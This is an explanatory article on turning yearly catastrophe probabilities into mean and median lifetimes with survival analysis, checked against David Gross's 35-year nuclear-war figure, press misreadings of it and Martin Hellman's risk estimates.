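# Turning yearly catastrophe probabilities into expected lifetimes, and the pitfalls

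## Yearly risk, survival curves and the meanings of "expected lifetime"

People who study or warn of very large disasters often state the danger as a chance per year, whether the disaster is nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, human extinction or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. This is hard to picture, so many speakers convert it into a span of time. The physicist David Gross, for example, converted a 2% yearly chance of nuclear war into about 35 years. The arithmetic comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that actuaries use to work out human life expectancy and engineers use to work out the working life of machines.

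A "lifetime" here is the time until a specified event, so its meaning depends on the event. If the event is human extinction, it is the remaining lifetime of the species. A nuclear war, however, could be a global catastrophe, a worldwide disaster that humanity may survive, in which case people would go on living after the "lifetime" ends. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

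### Compounding a yearly chance

The annual probability, p, is the chance that an event happens within one year, given that it has not happened before. To get through n years the world must get through each of them in turn, so the yearly chances of escape multiply to (1 − p)^n. The remainder is the cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at least once within the span:

cumulative probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

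Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons*, a guide to forecasting nuclear risks, illustrates this with a frequent flyer who takes a hundred flights in a year, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a significant delay. Adding the chances gives 100%, which is too high because some such flyers will have no delays and others will have more than one. The formula gives 63%. Adding is nearly accurate when the yearly probability is small and the period is short. For a 2% yearly risk over five years, it gives 10%, while the formula gives 9.6%.

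Forecasters often work the other way round and give a probability P for a whole span of n years. The matching annual probability is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 50% chance within a century becomes 0.69% a year, whereas plain division would give 0.5%. The gap widens as P grows. A 90% chance within ten years becomes 20.6% a year, not 9%. The formula finds the constant yearly chance that compounds to the stated total, but it cannot recover how the risk is spread over time. A forecaster who expects all of the danger in the century's last decade gets the same 0.69% as one who expects the danger to be level throughout.

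### The hazard rate and the survival curve

When a danger changes over time, statisticians use the hazard rate, h(t), which is the risk per unit of time at a given moment for something that has survived until then. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the risk of falls, points out that this is a rate and not a probability. Unlike a probability, a hazard can exceed 1, as the yearly hazard does for a machine that breaks down every six months on average. For the small risks common in this field, the yearly hazard and the annual probability are nearly equal. The exact conversion is h = −ln(1 − p), where p is the annual probability and ln is the natural logarithm, so an annual probability of 2% gives a hazard of 0.0202 a year and 10% gives 0.105.

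The survival curve, S(t), gives for each future date the probability that the event has not yet happened. It follows from the hazard by the same multiplication as before, with the years cut into slivers. In the derivation in *Survival Analysis Revisited*, the chance of getting through a sliver of length Δt is about 1 − h(t)Δt, and S(t) is the product of all such chances up to time t. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Since ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small, that sum is minus the total of all the pieces h(t)Δt, which is an integral. Undoing the logarithm leaves

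S(t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to t

The integral is the accumulated hazard, the area under the hazard curve up to a given time. Two histories with the same accumulated hazard give the same chance of survival, even if the dangers came in a different order.

### Mean, median and return period

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard h, under which the risk per year never changes. The accumulated hazard after t years is then ht, and the survival curve is the exponential S(t) = exp(−ht). "Expected lifetime" can refer to either of two numbers, and speakers do not always make clear which one they mean.

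One meaning of "expected lifetime" is the mean lifetime, the average waiting time until the event. It equals the area under the survival curve. If a thousand copies of the world all face the same hazard, each year adds one year to the total years lived for every copy still intact. The total over all years, divided by a thousand, is the average wait. It is also the sum of the fractions surviving each year, which is the area under the curve. For the survival curve exp(−ht), that area is 1/h.

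"Expected lifetime" can also mean the median lifetime, the time by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. With a constant hazard h, setting the survival probability exp(−ht) equal to one half gives a median of ln(2)/h, or about 0.69/h. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives a quick estimate in years. The median is also a half-life, because the chance of survival halves again over each further span of the same length.

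The median is shorter than the mean because a minority of very long waits pulls the average up. The chance of surviving to the mean is exp(−1), or 37%. *Exponential*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a part with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour. The part's mean time to failure is 100 hours, and the chance that it fails by then is 63.21%. A return period, as in "100-year flood", is one divided by the annual probability, so it is also a mean, and the event is more likely than not to happen within that period.

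| Annual probability | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime | Survival to 10 years | Survival to 50 years | Survival to 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 2% | 50 years | 34 years | 81.7% | 36.4% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 10 years | 6.6 years | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

The means here are 1/p, which counts the year of the event as a full year. The continuous formula, 1/h, gives a mean about half a year shorter, which matters only in the bottom row.

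### No memory and no due date

Under a constant hazard, the time already spent waiting has no effect on the time still to come. The chance of lasting x more years after lasting a years is S(a + x)/S(a), and with exponential curves the a cancels, leaving exp(−hx), the same as at the start. Statisticians call this memorylessness, and IEEE's *Exponential distribution* notes that no other continuous distribution has the property. At 2% a year, the mean wait is 50 years today. If 50 years then pass without the event, the mean wait is still 50 years. The event is not overdue, and the quiet half-century has not made the world any safer. (When the rate itself is uncertain, as in the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, quiet years do carry some information about it.)

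Memorylessness gives a second way to derive the mean, m. The wait always includes the first year, and with probability 1 − p that year passes without a catastrophe, leaving an expected further wait of m. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

Under a constant hazard, the first year is the most likely single year for the event, though a listener who hears "about 35 years" may well imagine that the risk is concentrated around that date. MathPages' *Failure Rates, MTBFs, and All That* uses the example of widgets that fail at a rate of one in ten per day. Out of a thousand, about 100 fail on the first day, 90 on the second and 81 on the third, because each day there are fewer left to fail. Likewise, the chance that a single event falls in year n is (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p, which shrinks every year. At 2% a year, the chance is 2% for the first year, 1.67% for the tenth and 1.01% for the thirty-fifth.

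The spread around the median is also very wide. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, calculated that a civilization under constant risk has a 5% chance of ending within about a thirteenth of its median lifetime and a 95% chance of ending within 4.3 times the median. At a risk of 2% a year, those periods are two and a half years and 148 years.

### When the hazard changes

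Few things have a constant hazard. NIST's examples include the ticks of a Geiger counter and the long middle of a machine's working life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (Stroustrup, 2018) mentions a mammal, the naked mole rat, whose risk of death hardly changes with age.

Human mortality is a familiar example of a rising hazard, with the risk of death doubling about every eight years, as Stroustrup reports. Bostrom's working paper on when to build superhuman AI, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), includes an estimate of life expectancy without ageing. According to a LessWrong post about the paper, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, he held the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds constant and arrived at 1,400 years. The median lifetime would then be 970 years. If the same death rate instead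 doubled every eight years, the median would be 51 years.

Milder growth in risk also shortens survival considerably. Sotos modelled civilizations in which some number of people or groups could each trigger a fatal technology. In one version of the model, median survival is 600 years if that number stays constant, but about 190 years if it grows by 1% a year.

If the hazard falls over time, the event may never happen, which a constant hazard rules out. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* warns that even a very low annual likelihood of nuclear war leads to near certainty over enough years, provided that the likelihood is "nondecreasing". According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), surviving for ever has a positive probability only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. If the hazard starts at 0.02 a year and shrinks continuously at 2%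 a year, the total area is 1, and the chance that the event never happens is exp(−1), or 37%. A slower decline may not be enough. A hazard of 1/(50 + t) after t years also starts at 0.02 and halves after 50 years, but its area grows without limit, so the event is certain to happen eventually.

Researchers disagree about whether the real hazard for humanity will fall. The hope that the present is a passing "time of perils" goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, among others, but the philosopher David Thorstad has objected that its supporters mostly assert it without arguing for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic argument that risk could first rise with technology and then decline, because societies become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer. Their result depends on policymakers making that trade and on wealth raising the demand for safety fast enough.

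### State risks and transition risks

In a third departure from the constant hazard, the risk jumps once and then subsides. The standard terms are state risk, which lasts as long as a situation lasts, and transition risk, which comes from going through a change once. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids are a state risk because, if we can't deflect them, the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than by 2029. Nuclear arsenals are another. For a transition risk, how long it takes matters much less, and the entry gives the arrival of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example.

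Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew both kinds as curves in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), following a suggestion to make a mortality table for the human species. He concluded that nobody knows enough to fill in such a table, but that the shapes of the curves are still useful. In his basic model of state risk, disasters of varying size strike at a steady rate, and a fixed share of them are large enough to kill everyone. The hazard is the rate multiplied by that share. If disasters struck once in 50 years and one in a hundred killed everyone, the hazard would be 0.02% a year and the mean lifetime 5,000 years. Slow recovery between disasters leaves humanity more vulnerable to the next one, which raises the hazard somewhat, but the curve remains exponential over long periods.

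On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant state risk is a straight line sloping down, and a transition risk is a vertical drop. Sandberg concluded from this that reducing a state risk early is worth more than reducing it late. If the hazard is 2% a year, halving it at once raises the chance of surviving a century from 13% to 37%, while halving it after 50 years raises the chance only to 22%. Sandberg also concluded that the date of a transition does not affect the chance of surviving to a later date, provided the size of the drop and the hazard afterwards stay the same. If the transition would lower a state risk, there is a reason to want it sooner, unless haste makes the drop bigger.

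The two kinds of risk can be hard to tell apart. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which technological progress is a series of dangerous experiments, each one a round of Russian roulette. Each experiment is a transition, but a society that runs them at a steady pace faces what looks like a constant yearly risk. The difference shows only if the society stops experimenting, which would end the risk from the experiments but not the risk from an existing arsenal.

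Annualising the risk from a one-off transition can greatly understate expected lifetime. Suppose the world faces a background risk of 0.1% a year and, at some point in the coming decade, a single transition with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The cumulative probability over ten years is about 21%. The annualising formula converts this to 2.3% a year, which implies a mean lifetime of 43 years. But the hazard returns to 0.1% a year after the transition, so the true mean lifetime, the area under the actual survival curve, is about 800 years.

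The trouble arises because the mean depends on the whole future curve, and a forecast usually covers only its start. Consider three hazards that all begin at 0.02 a year. One grows at 2% a year, one stays level and one shrinks at 2% a year. After ten years, the chances of survival are 80%, 82% and 83%, too close for a forecaster to tell apart, but the mean lifetimes are 30 years, 50 years and infinity. The median is less sensitive because it depends on the curve only until survival falls to 50%, but in all three cases that happens well after the first decade. Even for the level hazard, the first ten years contribute only about nine of the 50 years in the mean. The rest comes from assuming that the hazard will still be 2% a year long after the forecast ends.

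## David Gross's 35 years: nuclear war at 2% a year

David Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the force that holds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. He received a Special Breakthrough Prize in April 2026 and used the interviews around it to warn about nuclear war. In *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, a Live Science interview, Ghose asked him whether physicists would be closer to a single theory of all the forces in 50 years. Gross answered that the chances of living another 50 years "are very small" and that, because of the danger of nuclear war, "you have about 35 years".

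Gross said that after the Cold War, when arms control treaties were still in force, the chance of nuclear war was estimated at 1% a year. He did not say who made the estimates, though the engineer Martin Hellman is among those who have discussed a rate of about that size. Gross thought the risk had since doubled to 2% a year, which he converted into an "expected lifetime" of about 35 years.

Gross doubled the rate for political reasons. He said that arms treaties had lapsed, that three large nuclear powers were entering an arms race where there used to be two, and that nine countries now had the weapons. He also pointed to a major war in Europe, the US bombing of Iran, and how close India and Pakistan had come to war. New START, the last treaty limiting the largest arsenals, did expire in February 2026 (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*).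 But none of this is a reason to choose 2% over 1.5% or 4%. Gross called the figure "a crude estimate" and said he would like a solid one, though he believed he was being conservative. Some Slashdot readers, under the headline *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*, objected that the likelihood of war is a question for political scientists and military strategists, and that a Nobel Prize in physics gives no special insight into it.

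### What Gross wanted done

Gross offered the number as a reason to act. He told Live Science that some of the remedies were easy, starting with governments talking to each other. He hoped that nuclear weapons would be abolished one day, but he was not recommending it. For details he pointed to a July 2025 meeting in Chicago of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts, which he had helped to organise. Their declaration, *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), appeared in full in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The signatories asked all states to keep to a moratorium on nuclear testing, Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, and China to begin talks about its growing arsenal. They also wanted leaders to have more time to decide whether a warning of attack is real, at least two people to take part in any decision to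 use nuclear weapons, and the major powers to forgo massive spending on missile defence.

A follow-up meeting at the Vatican in July 2026 produced the Rome Declaration. According to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), the participants called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command and launch of nuclear weapons.

The Chicago declaration doesn't estimate how much each step would lower the risk. Gross gave a target in a Scientific American interview, *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*. He said that cutting the risk from 2% a year to 0.1% could give the world "a few hundred years" to solve more of its problems.

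### Checking the arithmetic

At a 2% chance of nuclear war each year, the median time to war is 34 years and the mean is 50, so Gross's 35 years is a half-life. He has called it one on other occasions. In March 2026 he told a physics conference in Erlangen, Germany, that "the half-life of humanity" was around 35 years, according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. In July he gave the half-life of civilization as 34 years and spoke of "a probability of one half", according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' press release *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026).

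In the April interviews, however, he used the terms "expected lifetime" and "mean lifetime". Physicists normally distinguish the mean lifetime of a radioactive atom from its half-life. Live Science added to the confusion with a bracketed note that defines the expected lifetime as the average time until a nuclear war, then compares the calculation to that of a half-life. A reader who relies on the note will think the average wait is 35 years, which would require a risk of nearly 3% a year.

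Gross's other conversions are also closer to half-lives than to means. He told Scientific American that a 1% yearly risk implies a mean lifetime of 67 years for someone born today, but the half-life at 1% is 69 years and the mean is 100. For a 0.1% risk, his "few hundred years" is somewhat low, because the half-life is 693 years and the mean is 1,000. It is more reasonable as a period people could plan on, since the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 300 years would be 74%.

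His verbal descriptions are harder to defend than his numbers. The table compares the descriptions with the chance of avoiding nuclear war at a constant 2% a year.

| Period | Chance of no nuclear war | Gross's description of the chance of living that long |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 36% | "very small" |
| 100 years | 13% | "very small" |
| 200 years | 1.8% | "infinitesimal" |

A 36% chance of 50 years without nuclear war is more than one in three. For that chance to be as low as 5%, the yearly risk would have to be 5.8%, almost three times Gross's figure. "Very small" is more defensible for 13%, or about one in eight. The 1.8% is low, but it is almost the same as the 2% yearly risk that Gross wants the public to worry about, so calling it infinitesimal implies that the yearly risk is infinitesimal too.

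The 200-year probability also assumes that the risk stays at 2% throughout, which doesn't fit easily with Gross's belief that it has doubled in about 30 years. If it kept doubling every 30 years, the half-life would be 25 years instead of 34. If governments took his advice and brought the risk back down to 1% after ten years, the half-life would be 59 years. Gross gave the 35 years as the outlook "unless something is done", so he was extending present conditions. A forecast would also need a view on whether governments will act.

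### Does a nuclear war kill everyone?

To convert the yearly probability of nuclear war into a person's expected lifetime, Gross has to assume how deadly the war would be. He told Scientific American he assumes that the person dies if a nuclear war happens, and called this "a pretty safe assumption".

Suppose instead that a nuclear war kills a given person with probability q. If wars come at a rate h, that person's yearly risk of dying in one is q × h, the same step as in Sandberg's model of extinction. With h at 2% and q at one half, the yearly risk of death is 1%, and the half-life doubles to 69 years. (This treats the danger as continuing at the same rate after a war that the person survives. If there could only ever be one nuclear war, the chance of dying in it could never exceed q, however long the wait.)

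The value of q depends heavily on the kind of war, and "a nuclear war" could mean anything from a single detonation to the use of whole arsenals. Gross told Scientific American that he feared a "small" nuclear war that would kill a few hundred million people. Three hundred million is about 4% of the world's population. If every nuclear war killed that many, an average person's yearly risk of dying in one would be 0.08%, with a half-life of more than 800 years.

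Robock and his co-authors reviewed what climate and crop models imply for larger wars. Most of the deaths would come from hunger, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. In the largest case they describe, a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of black smoke into the stratosphere, and about 6 billion people starve, nearly three-quarters of humanity. In smaller wars, famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people.

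These are rough figures. The modellers reached 6 billion by assuming that international trade stops and that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest no food. Robock and colleagues say the real toll could well be higher, because the models leave out fallout, ruined transport and the loss of fertiliser and seeds. But how cities would burn and how much smoke they would produce is a crucial uncertainty, and less smoke would mean a smaller famine. A United Nations panel is due to publish a new study of the effects in 2027.

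The models also show large differences between countries, so q depends on where a person lives. Gross was talking to Lee Billings, a journalist based in New York, and pointed out that one missile could drop ten half-megaton bombs on the area. His assumption may well hold for a New York family in a full-scale war, but it is much less reliable when applied to everyone alive.

Some experts think that nuclear war could also cause human extinction. François Diaz-Maurin, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said in Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* that an all-out war could easily destroy humanity. But even the 6 billion deaths in the worst case that Robock and colleagues describe would leave about 2 billion survivors, roughly the world's population a century ago. Extinction would require something further, such as a social collapse from which the survivors never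 recovered, the use of biological weapons in the same war, or a return to much larger arsenals. Nobody has a reliable probability for this. If one nuclear war in a hundred led to extinction, a 2% yearly chance of war would mean a 0.02% yearly chance of extinction, and humanity's half-life would be about 3,500 years.

A collapse of civilization lies between these two outcomes, with its own unknown probability. Gross used his 35 years for all three. He presented it as the half-life of humanity in Erlangen, the lifetime of a journalist's children in Scientific American, and, give or take a year, the half-life of civilization in Lindau. He also told Live Science that alien civilizations have never contacted us because "they've killed themselves", which explains their silence only if such wars end civilizations for good.

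### The interviewer's children

In the Scientific American interview, Gross asked Billings whether he had children and how long he expected them to live. Billings had two sons, aged 11 and 6, and hoped they would live to at least 75 to 80. Gross replied that, at a 2% yearly risk of nuclear war, their mean lifetime might be just 35 years.

A child can die of ordinary causes as well as in a war, and neither the 34-year half-life nor the 50-year mean takes this into account. When two causes of death are independent, their hazards add, so the chance of escaping both is the product of the two survival curves. The simplest version gives each boy about 70 more years of ordinary life and then certain death. Up to that point his survival curve is exp(−ht), where h is the yearly risk of dying in a war, and afterwards it is zero. The mean remaining life is the area under this curve:

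mean remaining life = (1 − exp(−hL)) / h, where L is the number of ordinary years left

With h = 0.02 and L = 70, this is (1 − exp(−1.4)) / 0.02, or about 38 years. Gross's 35 is nearly right as the mean remaining life of a child if every nuclear war is fatal. The 50-year mean does not apply to the boys because about 12 of those years come from the possibility that war starts more than 70 years from now, when both would have died anyway.

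There is no sign that Gross did this calculation, and his figure for a 1% yearly risk suggests that he did not. At that risk, a newborn who would otherwise live 80 years has a mean lifetime of 55 years. Gross said 67, which is close to the half-life of 69. The half-life and a child's mean lifetime happen to be close at a 2% risk, but they differ by 14 years at 1%.

By the same formula, someone who would otherwise live another 40 years would have a mean of 28 years left at a 2% yearly risk of death, and someone who would otherwise live another 20 would have 16. "You have about 35 years" is thus too long for many adult readers, some of whom did not have 35 years left even without the added risk. The average loss is largest for the young, at 32 years for the child, 12 for the person with 40 years left, and between three and four for the person with 20.

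The next table keeps the chance of war at 2% a year and varies the chance that a war kills the child.

| Chance that a war kills the child | Yearly risk of death by war | Half-life, ignoring other causes of death | Mean remaining life of a child with 70 ordinary years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 34 years | 38 years |
| 75% | 1.5% | 46 years | 43 years |
| 50% | 1% | 69 years | 50 years |
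| 25% | 0.5% | 138 years | 59 years |
| 10% | 0.2% | 346 years | 65 years |

The 75% row roughly matches the worst famine in the models, and the 25% row is near the upper end for smaller wars. Even at 25%, the child loses 11 years of life on average, so the danger is very serious even if most people would survive the war. The table also shows that at Gross's target of a 0.1% chance of war a year, the child would live almost 68 more years on average, even if every war were fatal.

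Hellman has expressed the risk of war over an ordinary lifespan, which avoids means and medians and is harder to mistake for a prediction about a particular year. According to ZME Science, he estimated that even if nuclear deterrence could be expected to work for 1,000 years, a child born today would have almost a 10% chance of not living out a natural life. The formula gives about 8% for a life of 80 to 90 years. At 2% a year, each of Billings's sons would have a one-in-four chance of living out his natural life, again assuming that every war is fatal.

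### How 35 years became a date

Gross estimated only the chance of a nuclear war, but most of the press coverage in April used his arithmetic to describe a threat to humanity's existence. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quoted the words "crude estimate" but told its readers that humanity could face an "existential catastrophe within roughly 35 years". The Daily Mail used almost the same phrase in a story on 20 April, the opening of which survives in Climateer Invest's blog post *Chilling warning from Nobel physicist as date is set for humanity's final destruction* (2026).

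News coverage also left out the odds. Slashdot's headline had Gross predicting that humankind "won't survive another 50 years", although at 2% a year there is a 36% chance that no nuclear war happens in that time. Seddon (2026), in *Nobel Peace Prize winner has chilling warning for when humanity will end*, wrote on LADbible that, in Gross's view, none of us is likely to survive past 2060. The chance of reaching 2060 without a nuclear war is about 50%, so calling survival unlikely is wrong even if every nuclear war would kill everyone. The headline also names the wrong prize, since Gross won the Nobel Prize in Physics. A day later, Watson (2026), in *Nobel Physicist Predicts ‘End-Date’ For Modern Civilization*, treated the half-life as a deadline.

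Gross is partly responsible. He had said "you have about 35 years" without giving a probability, and had discussed humanity's chances of surviving another 100 or 200 years as if any nuclear war would end humanity. In its article on game theory, Scientific American included the probability but misread "the half-life of humanity" as a 50% chance that the species will be extinct in a little more than three decades, though that is a natural reading of the phrase. Psychologists have studied a similar problem with the term "100-year flood", which people can also mistake for a schedule.

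Parolari (2026) reported the estimate accurately in a short article, *Un Nobel de Física hizo una cuenta sobre cuánto tiempo podría quedarle*, published by the Spanish edition of Gizmodo on 23 September. Parolari gave the chance of 35 years without nuclear war as 49% and the cumulative probability of war over 50 years as 64%. Parolari also explained that the 2% is a personal judgement, that a nuclear war would not automatically mean extinction, and that 35 years does not mean humanity will disappear in 2061. Two days later, however, 24 Канал told Ukrainian readers in *Нобелівський лауреат вважає, що людство не проживе більше 50 років* (2026) that a Nobel laureate believes humanity will not live for more than 50 years.

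## Martin Hellman's estimate: when the yearly rate is uncertain

Gross's estimate started from a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor at Stanford and a co-inventor of public key cryptography, has worked since the 1980s on the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail. He thinks the evidence supports a rate of about 1% a year, but only as an order of magnitude, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Someone this unsure of the rate can't simply average the possible rates and convert the average into an expected lifetime.

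### An upper and a lower bound

Hellman and Cerf (2021), in *An existential discussion*, debated whether anyone should put a number on the risk of nuclear war. Hellman begins his half with two rates that are plainly wrong. At 1% a day, war would be almost certain within a year. At one in a million a year, deterrence would work for about a million years on average, which he considers far too optimistic given the number of near misses.

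He then rules out 10% a year because the world has gone about 60 years under nuclear deterrence without any use of the weapons in war. At 10% a year, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 500. He considers 0.1% a year too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years. Hellman's chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a longer version of the argument, counts one major crisis in the 66 years since 1955, over Cuba in 1962. At that pace there would be 15 such crises in 1,000 years, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

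That leaves 1% as the nearest power of ten, with a range from about 0.3% to 3%. The half-life is 69 years at 1%, but it could be from 23 to 230 years. Over the 85-year life of a child born today, the chance of a nuclear war would be 57% at the 1% rate, 25% at the low end of the range and 92% at the high end.

The lower bound is the weaker of the two because it depends on how often a major crisis leads to war. One crisis in 66 years is a rate of 1.5% a year, so the yearly rate of war exceeds 0.1% only if more than about one crisis in 15 leads to war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, which would make the yearly rate 0.5% to 0.8%. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at one in 100, which would make the yearly rate 0.015%, far below Hellman's lower bound. At that risk, 15 crises would have only a 14% chance of producing a war.

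### Multiplying along a chain of events

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. They break the accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the one before, and multiply. In 2008, Hellman applied this method to nuclear war, considering only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. His Stanford course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012), goes through the calculation.

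| Step | Hellman's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
| A crisis follows | 1 in 3 | One of the three events led to a crisis |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | What Kennedy's circle said about the odds in 1962 |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Hellman's judgement |

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman calls this a lower bound on the total risk, since a war could also start in other ways. That is true only if his figures for the Cuban route are not too high.

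The first two steps together rest on a single historical data point. Multiplying three events in 50 years by one crisis in three events gives one crisis in 50 years, and the result is the same however many potential triggers Hellman counts. In his later chapter, he merged the two steps, reasoning that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

The last two steps are mostly judgement. Hellman gave little weight to Bundy's 1% because Bundy did not know in 1962 that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and because Kennedy's advisers gave little thought to whether the Soviets had battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. It is also unclear whether Kennedy's odds already referred to full-scale nuclear war. If they did, the fourth step, which Hellman included to avoid seeming alarmist, is unnecessary and the range becomes 0.2% to 1% a year.

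### Other estimates, and what they are estimates of

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a narrower event, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They gave each step a range of possible values and ran the model 10,000 times. The yearly probability had a mean of 2% and a median of 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

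The mean is higher than the median because a few runs combine several high values. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that treats AI catastrophe as a similar chain, explains that one low step is enough to make the whole product low, so low results are more common than a reader might guess from the mean.

Nobody has good data on whether a leader would launch after a serious false alarm. Barrett and his co-authors know of one case of a leader explicitly considering it, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Their method treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, then adjusts for the absence of launches. After one alarm and no launch, it gives an average launch probability of one in three, which depends more on the starting assumption than on the evidence. They also took their crisis rate from Hellman, so the similarity between their result and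 his is not independent support.

Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counted two major incidents, the Cuban crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, and estimated that such incidents happen once every 57 years on average. He assumed that each has roughly a 44% chance of causing a nuclear war and a nuclear winter. His main result is an 11% chance of such a catastrophe within 40 years, or 0.29% a year. But his stated inputs imply a 27% chance within 40 years, or 0.8% a year.

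The largest survey of specialists gives lower figures than Hellman's. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts' median answer was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, equivalent to 0.24% and 0.05% a year over 21 years. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or from 0.05% to 1% a year, which puts Hellman's central estimate at the top of that range. Full-scale nuclear war is only one way nuclear weapons could kill 10 million people, so the survey's figures for such a war alone would be even further below Hellman's.

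Participants also estimated how much certain events would raise the risk, which gives a rough check on Hellman's last two steps. If fighting between the United States and Russia killed 500 people, the median expert's estimate would triple to about 15%, and the median superforecaster's would rise to about 3%. After a deliberate nuclear detonation other than a test, the estimates would be about 20% and 7%. These estimates include other routes to catastrophe, so the chance of escalation from the event itself would be somewhat lower. The experts' 20% is within Hellman's 10–50% range for the final step, while the superforecasters' 7% is below it.

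The next table puts the estimates on a yearly basis. The older surveys come from the review by Williams and colleagues.

| Event | Who made the estimate | As stated | Per year | Half-life at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war after a Cuban crisis | Hellman, 2008 | 0.02–0.5% a year | 0.02–0.5% | 140–3,500 years |
| Full-scale nuclear war from any cause | Hellman, 2021 | About 1% a year | 1% | 69 years |
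| US or Russian launch after a false alarm | Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | Mean of 2% a year | 2% | 34 years |
| Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Graves, 2019 | 11% in 40 years | 0.29% | 240 years |
| Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% in 50 years | 0.68% | 100 years |
| Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% | 31 years |
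| Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 50 security experts, 2015 | 5% in 25 years | 0.2% | 340 years |
| More than 10 million deaths | 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% | 280 years |
| More than 10 million deaths | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% | 1,400 years |
| More than 10 million deaths | 401 members of the US public, 2024 | 10% by 2045 | 0.5% | 140 years |
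| Death of at least 10% of humanity | 12 experts, 2022 | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% | 650 years |
| Death of at least 10% of humanity | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% | 1,300 years |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. The 2005 survey has the highest rate largely because it includes terrorism, which most of its respondents thought was the most likely source of an attack. But the definitions don't explain all of the differences. The two groups of superforecasters arrived at the same yearly rate, even though one threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 80 times the threshold in the 2024 study.

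The yearly rate also depends on the end date. Before publication, Open Nuclear Network, which supported the 2024 study, described the study's result as a 1-in-20 chance by 2100, or 0.092% a year. The published study gives the same 5% chance by 2045, which makes the yearly rate more than two and a half times as high.

### Averaging over several possible rates

Suppose someone gives equal weight to hazard rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% a year. These are Hellman's central estimate and his two bounds, though he would give the bounds much less weight. The mean rate is 3.7% a year, which suggests a mean lifetime of 27 years. But the mean lifetimes at the three rates are 1,000, 100 and 10 years, which average 370 years.

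The correct mean lifetime is 370 years. A person who is unsure of the rate should work out the chance of survival at each rate and average the results:

S(t) = [exp(−0.001t) + exp(−0.01t) + exp(−0.1t)] / 3

At 50 years the three terms are 95%, 61% and 0.7%, so the chance of survival is 52%. Using the mean rate of 3.7% would give 16%. The median lifetime is 59 years, compared with 19 years at the mean rate.

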